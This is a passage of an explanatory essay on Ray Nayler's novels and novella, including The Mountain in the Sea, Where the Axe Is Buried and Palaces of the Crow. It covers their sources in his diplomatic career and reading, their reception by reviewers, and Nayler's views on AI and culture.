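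People misunderstand each other too. Altantsetseg speaks through a faulty translating device. In *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews The Mountain in the Sea by Ray Nayler*, Wolfe (2022) took this as an early sign of the book's main theme. In his review, *System recognition*, Liptak points out that the slaves on the *Sea Wolf* have to talk with the AI in charge of them to keep it from working them to death.

Octopus culture is the hardest part of the premise to believe, because most octopuses live alone and die within a few years, so they have little chance to teach their young. The notes to Many Minds (2023), a podcast on which Nayler appeared, mention Octopolis, a real site off Australia where octopuses do gather. Nayler imagined such a group developing much further.

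### Sentience and symbols

Nayler does not like people to call *The Mountain in the Sea* a book about a sentient octopus. He thinks real octopuses are plainly sentient, meaning that they can feel and perceive, and he told Locus that anyone who wants to find a sentient octopus should "just look for an octopus". The novel's fictional species also communicates with symbols, which are signs that, like words, get their meaning from convention. Symbols let their users discuss things that are not there, including possible futures and imaginary pasts.

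The difference affects what humans owe the octopuses. In a podcast recorded in 2025 or later, the host asked Nayler whether sentience is what makes a being matter morally. Nayler said he thought so, and that a being with more awareness can probably suffer more, according to Sentientism's episode notes, *"The Mountain In The Sea" author Ray Nayler*. On this view, ordinary octopuses mattered before any of them wrote a symbol. Ha's discovery makes them harder to ignore and more profitable for DIANIMA to exploit.

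### Did diplomacy make the book?

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says Nayler's novel "takes clear advantage of his professional work". The novel does draw on that work for Côn Đảo, the endangered park and the campaign for a charismatic animal. Diplomacy also contributed to the novel's politics. It is set after the decline of the nation state, in a world of redrawn borders and places such as the Ho Chi Minh Autonomous Trade Zone. In Kosovo, Nayler used to tell Albanians that they would have almost nothing in common with an Albanian from 1,000 years ago, and almost everything in common with a Serb of their own age in Belgrade.

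Some of the other experience came from jobs Nayler held abroad before he became a diplomat. He learned about Turkmen families as a Peace Corps volunteer. He also names Afghanistan, where he worked for the exchange organisation, as an inspiration for the novel's politics. He saw it as a honeycomb of mountain valleys, each with its own culture and little contact with the next, rather than as one nation.

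Nayler's interest in octopuses goes back even further. He wrote a school report on them in the fifth grade, when he was about ten, and at university he told friends how clever they were. This explains why he knew and liked the animal, while the dugong campaign helps explain why he thought readers would respond to it.

Films influenced the plot a good deal. Nayler's father took him to *Alien* by mistake when he was three, and it left a deep impression. *Arrival* (2016), in which a linguist learns to read an alien script, influenced the plot more. Nayler admired the film but thought the task would be far harder, and he wanted to treat it with proper biology. He had also written a novella about trying to understand an alien species, and he used so much of it in the novel that he could no longer publish the novella. So he already had a first-contact story before he moved it to Vietnam and made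 the aliens octopuses.

The theory came from biosemiotics, the study of how living things make and interpret signs. At Santa Cruz in the 1990s, Nayler read Kaja Silverman's *The Subject of Semiotics* and walked around town afterwards feeling as if he were on drugs. He later read Jesper Hoffmeyer, a Danish biologist who treated life as an exchange of signs. *Review of The Mountain in the Sea* (Boothby, 2025) traces this influence in the novel. Its four parts are titled Qualia, Umwelt, Semiosphere and Autopoiesis, all terms from this kind of theory. Between the chapters are extracts from *How Oceans Think*, a fictional book by the character Ha, modelled on *How Forests Think* (2013) by the anthropologist Eduardo Kohn.

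Nayler's reading of Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher he calls his greatest influence, is the biggest difficulty for the claim that the book came from his diplomatic work. Peirce held that a sign has meaning only through the interpretation it produces. That is most of the argument about the American and his mother, and Nayler encountered this idea seven years before he left for Turkmenistan. Living abroad showed him how often the problem of interpretation arises and how much harm it does. It probably also made him more pessimistic than a theorist would be.

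On a night dive off Côn Đảo, in Vietnam, Nayler came close to a young cuttlefish, a relative of the octopus, and felt strongly that it was trying to communicate. "Maybe that was the spark," he told the novelist Eliot Peper in *Don't be afraid of your own depth*, though he didn't start the novel until years later.

Without the posting, Nayler would probably still have written a first-contact novel, quite possibly with octopuses in it. But it would have been set somewhere else, and the sea might have mattered less.

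### Publication and reviews

Nayler expected to have trouble selling the book, but he found an agent, Seth Fishman, and a publisher, the MCD imprint of Farrar, Straus and Giroux. He jokes that his overnight success took thirty years. The novel came out on 4 October 2022. It won the Locus Award for best first novel in 2023 and was a finalist for the Nebula Award and the Ray Bradbury Prize. Weidenfeld & Nicolson published it in Britain. According to the paperback's page on the website of Headline, another British publisher, the novel was also shortlisted for the 2024 Arthur C. Clarke Award.

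Most reviewers liked the novel. Wolfe thought its discussion of alien communication was the most fascinating since Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", the basis for *Arrival*. He sometimes felt he was reading a novel about the ethics of AI grafted onto another about octopuses, but decided the two themes suited each other. Liptak was enthusiastic too, though he disclosed in the interview that he and Nayler have the same agent. Saigoneer's reviewer had trouble following the jumps between storylines. Boothby loved the philosophy but accepted that readers who already knew the ideas might feel preached to.

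Szremski made the most serious criticism. She admired the extracts from the invented books and enjoyed the ideas, but found the rest thin. She objected to waves that repeatedly "sibilate", cables that form spiderwebs and also snake, and explosions that turn the night sky a "pumpkin" colour. Most of all, she wanted more of the characters' inner lives. In China Miéville's *Embassytown* (2011), beginning to use metaphor upends the aliens' whole experience of the world, and she wanted to know whether Nayler's octopuses had suffered anything similar.

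Nayler can defend staying out of the octopuses' heads, because the book is about how little humans can know of another species. That defence doesn't cover Ha, Eiko or Rustem. One of his habits from abroad may even have made the problem worse. He told Liptak that he rarely describes what his characters look like, because readers in different cultures draw different conclusions from appearance. This is considerate, but it gives readers less help in imagining the characters.

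Readers' view of *The Mountain in the Sea* changed within months of its publication. In October 2022, some complained that it had too few octopuses. By January, after the release of ChatGPT, people were discussing it as a novel about artificial intelligence, and Nayler noticed that a long review in *New Scientist* never mentioned the octopus. According to the notes to a 2024 episode of the podcast Eating the Fantastic, he still thinks the book's greatest effect has been culinary, presumably because some readers have stopped eating octopus.

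## What did Nayler publish after the first novel, and what do the books take from experience?

Nayler followed *The Mountain in the Sea* with a novella and two novels, each published a little over a year after the last. He shifted his settings from Vietnam to Russia and the lands it has ruled. *The Tusks of Extinction* is set in Russia, *Where the Axe Is Buried* partly in a future state with strong Soviet features, and *Palaces of the Crow* in Lithuania under Stalin and Hitler. Nayler had worked in Russia and Central Asia for years, but none of his known jobs took him to Lithuania.

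### *The Tusks of Extinction*

The novella, published in January 2024, takes place decades after the last elephant has died. Russian scientists have recreated the woolly mammoth, but the new animals have no older mammoths to teach them how to live. The scientists take the stored mind of Damira, an elephant expert whom poachers murdered before elephants died out, and put it into a mammoth so that she can lead the herd. Ivory hunters then come for the mammoths. The project has also sold a rich man the right to shoot one.

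De-extinction is the attempt to recreate an extinct species or an animal much like it. On the podcast Eating the Fantastic, Nayler discussed why people will probably never truly bring a species back, and how changes in culture can affect evolution. The novella's plot connects these subjects. Scientists might rebuild a mammoth's body from its genes, but a calf also has to learn where to feed in winter and what to fear, and that knowledge was lost when the last herd died. In the novella, the mammoths have to learn it from a woman who knew elephants. Nayler sees a similar problem in translation, which keeps the words but loses their context.

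In his 2024 interview with Liptak, Nayler said that becoming a father had made him think harder about what people are doing to nature. He keeps asking whether they are "being good ancestors", and believes they are not. He argues that responsibility depends on what people know. Someone who walks past a dying stranger hidden from view has done nothing wrong, but someone who sees the stranger and keeps walking is responsible. He says that people in the 1950s did not understand what burning coal would do to the atmosphere, but that they do now. He blames wealthy people most, including himself. The hunters in *Tusks* have even less excuse, since they know what happened to the elephants.

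The closest match in Nayler's working life is the conservation programme on Côn Đảo, which also dealt with poaching. The Russian setting probably draws more on his years with the exchange organisation.

*The Tusks of Extinction* won the 2025 Hugo Award for best novella and was a finalist for the Nebula and Locus awards. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the mammoth's point of view "powerfully rendered".

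### *Where the Axe Is Buried*

Nayler's second novel came out in April 2025. It sets two kinds of government side by side, and both depend on machines.

The Federation is an authoritarian state whose President stays in power by downloading his mind into one new body after another, so its people cannot hope that he will die and be replaced by someone better. Krotov, the head of the security services, has agents and assassins everywhere, according to the publisher's description on LibraryThing.

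In the novel, Western countries have handed power to AI Prime Ministers, a change called "rationalization". The AIs are supposed to be more efficient, objective and peaceful than human politicians. M. L. Clark, who reviewed the novel for Strange Horizons, thought they only reproduced the old systems in shinier packaging. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the AIs cannot treat the future as unwritten. That would be a serious flaw in a government, because a machine that plans from past data tends to repeat the past, even when a society needs to change course.

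Zoya, a veteran activist exiled to the northern forest, wrote *The Forever Argument*, which has inspired a revolutionary movement. Westerners buy the book in airports, while people in the Federation risk punishment for owning it. Zoya no longer believes in it and now sees her writing as a way of hiding her own powerlessness. A group of activists nevertheless draws her into a plot to assassinate the President and replace him, presumably because killing one body would only bring on the next. The plotters also need a neuroscience invention by Lilia, a scientist who guards it against misuse and has disappeared from London.

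Most of the other characters are not heroes. Palmer, the man Lilia left behind, was not curious about the system he lived in until he lost her. The President's doctor, Nikolai, knows he has been a coward all his life. Nurlan works for the parliament of a republic that an AI governs. He acts against the system because he has fallen for a false identity, not out of conviction, and his attempt to save the country goes badly wrong. Clark found such people more convincing than the exceptional minds of Zoya and Lilia.

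Meanwhile an experimental artificial mind in the West malfunctions, and both blocs start to crumble. According to the Encyclopedia, people do not become much wiser as a result. This fits what Nayler told Liptak about institutions a year before the novel came out. He thinks bureaucracies and corporations come to behave like living things and will fight for survival even at the expense of the people in them. If he is right, removing a President or an AI leaves most of the institution in place.

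Clark read the two blocs as different ways of managing the same ruin. The novel makes them less alike than that, since a person who can buy Zoya's book at an airport is much freer than one who has to hide it.

In Cosmic Log's *Dictators exploit new technologies in fact and fiction* (2025), Nayler said he wanted to explore how ordinary people might fight an autocracy that uses technology as a weapon. He hoped readers would finish the book wondering what they should do and then talk to someone about it, though he offers no programme himself. Zoya makes a similar request in *The Forever Argument*, asking someone to write the book that counters hers.

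### Life in closed states

Nayler drew on his work in Russia and other former Soviet republics for *Where the Axe Is Buried*, according to Cosmic Log. He worked in Russia for the exchange organisation, not for the Peace Corps or the Foreign Service, as Cosmic Log suggests. His time in Turkmenistan with the Peace Corps was the closest he came to living in something like the novel's Federation. The country's president had renamed the port of Krasnovodsk Türkmenbaşy, after himself.

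In *Conversation III*, a discussion with the writer and translator Andy Dudak, Nayler (2021) called the Soviet Union an empire that held almost the same territory and peoples as the Russian Empire. He said the people he met there saw the benefits and opportunities of empire as well as its drawbacks. Dudak, who had lived in Kazakhstan, remembered older people who missed Soviet times. Such attitudes may be why *Where the Axe Is Buried* has so many characters who cooperate with the state or ignore it for as long as they can. The character Nurlan has a name common in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, both countries where Nayler worked.

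Fantasy Literature recommended the book for its spy-thriller atmosphere and its insights into dictatorship, and attributed both to Nayler's master's degree in diplomacy and his work in eastern Europe. Central Asia is a more likely source, because he spent more of his career there. Clark admired his sympathy for weak people in bad systems. In June 2026 the blogger tarvolon (2026), in *Historical Speculative Novel Review*, recalled being wowed by Nayler's debut, *The Mountain in the Sea*, but said the last couple of his works had not quite reached that level.

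### Essays and remarks on technology

Nayler (2023) made a related argument about culture in *AI and the Rise of Mediocrity*, an essay for TIME that November. He described ChatGPT and image generators as programs that predict the likeliest next word or pixel from human work "scraped and stolen" from the internet. He thought they were useful for lists, notes and filler but would never write a great novel, because creative work depends on the least predictable choice. The danger was that people would accept lesser work. Mass production had required both workers whom a factory could train in minutes and customers who would settle for "good enough". Americans accept grainy supermarket tomatoes because many have never tasted a good one. He argued that AI would lower people's taste in books and films in the same way, and that they might not notice. He also rejected the idea that AI makes its users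 creative, comparing them to someone who assembles an IKEA bookshelf and calls himself a carpenter.

Nayler was describing the chatbots of 2023, and his claim that such systems cannot truly innovate has not held up well. His test for creativity is also too simple, since the least predictable next word is usually nonsense. His argument about taste is stronger, because companies can lower their customers' expectations however capable the machines are. In 2025 he told Cosmic Log that he had not expected his novel about AI and repression to be so timely, and hoped it would look naive in ten or twenty years. Speaking more broadly to the journalist Chris Hedges in May 2026, in *A Discussion on the New Novel 'Palaces of the Crow'*, he criticised "extractive individualism", the belief that a person or company can take from the world without limit and owes nothing back. His fictional machines can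 be kind, though. In "A Gray Magic", a 2024 story in *Asimov's*, a hospice chatbot encourages a dying young woman to make the most of the time she has left.

### *Palaces of the Crow*

Nayler's third novel, published on 19 May 2026, is about people who do give back. It begins in June 1941, as Germany invades the Soviet Union. Neriya, a Jewish doctor's daughter who wants to be a biologist, spends her summers in a Lithuanian village, where she has made friends with the crows. One morning a crow called Buster leads her into the forest, so she survives when the village is destroyed. Czesław comes from a family of Polish descent who hunt in Siberia. The Red Army has taken him although he is under age, and he flees after the Germans destroy his unit. Kezia, a Roma girl who has escaped the killing of her family, finds a boy who cannot speak and whose name nobody knows, and takes him with her.

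The four share an underground shelter through the winter and hide from soldiers, partisans and bandits. Neriya teaches Kezia to read, and Czesław teaches Neriya to hunt. The crows protect the four, who often don't notice. In the second half of the book, a survivor looks back on these events decades later, in Soviet Lithuania. By then the characters have learned how intelligent the crows are and have to decide what they owe them. Neriya wants to publish what she has seen, as a scientist should, but she knows people might harm the crows if they found out. Ha's discovery puts the octopuses of *The Mountain in the Sea* in similar danger.

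### Mutual aid

Nayler told the writer Renan Bernardo (2026) that *Mutual Aid* (1902), by the Russian naturalist and anarchist Peter Kropotkin, directly inspired the novel. Kropotkin had watched herds and flocks in Siberia, where the summers are short but rich in food. Nayler told Hedges that, in Kropotkin's theory, animals cooperate when they have enough to eat. Competition begins when food runs short, but even then it does not always replace cooperation. Kropotkin therefore saw ending poverty as a practical task that had to come early, because starving people can do little for one another. The novel takes up the harder case of cooperation under scarcity, through four hunted children who have almost nothing.

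Nayler also makes an argument about the ecological niche, the set of conditions a species is suited to live in. He argues that a single crow has to survive only in its flock, which in turn survives in the forest. Humans likewise live in a society that protects them from the world outside. A child alone in the woods has lost this protection, and the four in the shelter build a small replacement for it.

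People and crows also help each other in the novel. A hermit who once lived in the shelter, a First World War veteran, was kind to the crows, and Neriya played with them for years. The crows later help the children, and the survivors help the crows. Nayler based this on real behaviour. Crows remember faces, and people who treat an injured crow sometimes end up on good terms with its whole flock. Crows also take some risk to join together and drive off hawks that don't directly threaten them.

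Nayler admits that crows sometimes turn on one of their own and kill it, for reasons no biologist can explain. He thinks people are capable of cruelty too, but that mutual aid outweighs it in the end, "although maybe not in any particular moment". Lithuania severely tests that belief, because German forces and their local helpers murdered about nine in ten of the country's Jews. He mentions Lithuanians who took children out of the ghettos and hid them for years, but says this happened less there than in Poland. Such cases prove that some people will risk their lives for strangers under the worst conditions, but not that most will.

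Nayler also wrote the book as an answer to William Golding's *Lord of the Flies* (1954), in which schoolboys stranded on an island turn on each other. He told Hedges that Golding had based it on a real group of boys, who in fact shared out the chores and lived in peace. The best-known such case, involving six Tongan boys, began in 1965, eleven years after the novel, so it cannot have been Golding's source, but it is still a good counterexample. Nayler also told Bernardo that Kropotkin was responding directly to Charles Darwin. Kropotkin's main target was Thomas Huxley, who had described nature as a fight between gladiators, and Kropotkin believed he was following Darwin.

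### Why the Second World War?

Nayler's editor, Sean McDonald, calls *Palaces of the Crow* a "speculative novel of the near past". Nayler told Hedges that the Second World War shaped the present world, including its borders, its weapons and the way people regard one another. He set the book in the region that the historian Timothy Snyder calls the Bloodlands, where the Nazi and Soviet regimes killed 14 million civilians and prisoners of war between 1933 and 1945. People there had no good side to join and could not know how the war would end.

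His interest in what people have forgotten about the war goes back to the Peace Corps. In Türkmenbaşy he admired the stone railway station, and his taxi driver told him that Japanese prisoners of war had built it, along with the road and the blocks of flats. The driver took him to a hilltop cemetery, where he saw a fairly new monument in Japanese. Back in Ashgabat, the Japanese ambassador told him it was the work of a group of Japanese women who recover the remains of the war dead. Nayler had read many books about the war but had never heard of these prisoners. He concluded that countries were replacing the real war with a more convenient story.

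He told Hedges that none of the prisoners had gone home. This is wrong. The Soviet Union held roughly 600,000 Japanese, and most returned within about five years, though tens of thousands died. But the episode clearly stayed with him. In *Palaces of the Crow*, one character reflects that the Soviet Union has removed inconvenient memories from its history, and is sure that the West is doing the same. To show how writing lets the dead go on speaking to the living, Nayler also begins chapters with extracts from the diary of the dead hermit, whose ideas the children take up.

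The taxi ride gave him a reason to write about the war, but he still had to learn about Lithuania. He told Bernardo that he had some experience of the region but knew Russia, Central Asia and the Caucasus better, so he had to work harder. In *Palaces of the Crow*, a guest post for Barnes & Noble named after the novel, he described visiting archives, ghettos and ruined Jewish villages, and reading the memoirs of partisans and Holocaust survivors. At one point he was on his hands and knees in a forest meadow, photographing every herb.

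### Reviews of *Palaces of the Crow*

Reviewers liked the novel. Publishers Weekly's review, *Palaces of the Crow* (2026), praised its intricate construction, and Shelf Awareness' review, *Palaces of the Crow* (2026), called it "stunning". The blogger tarvolon, who had been slightly disappointed by the previous books, thought it might be Nayler's best and gave it 19 out of 20. In September, the blog Nerds of a Feather called it "desperately sad" and singled out the bond between the children. The reviewer thought Nayler had made that bond more a means of survival than a heart-warming friendship, and that it blurs the boundaries between the children and marks them for life.

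The reviewers disagree about how unnatural the crows are. For tarvolon, they are clearly more intelligent than real crows, and the children's meeting with them late in the book is much like first contact. The Nerds of a Feather reviewer thought the story leaned towards fantasy, but could also find ordinary explanations for its stranger moments. The reviewer considered this ambiguity a clever choice because the children cannot investigate what they see. Nayler told Bernardo that the book is neither fantasy nor magical realism.
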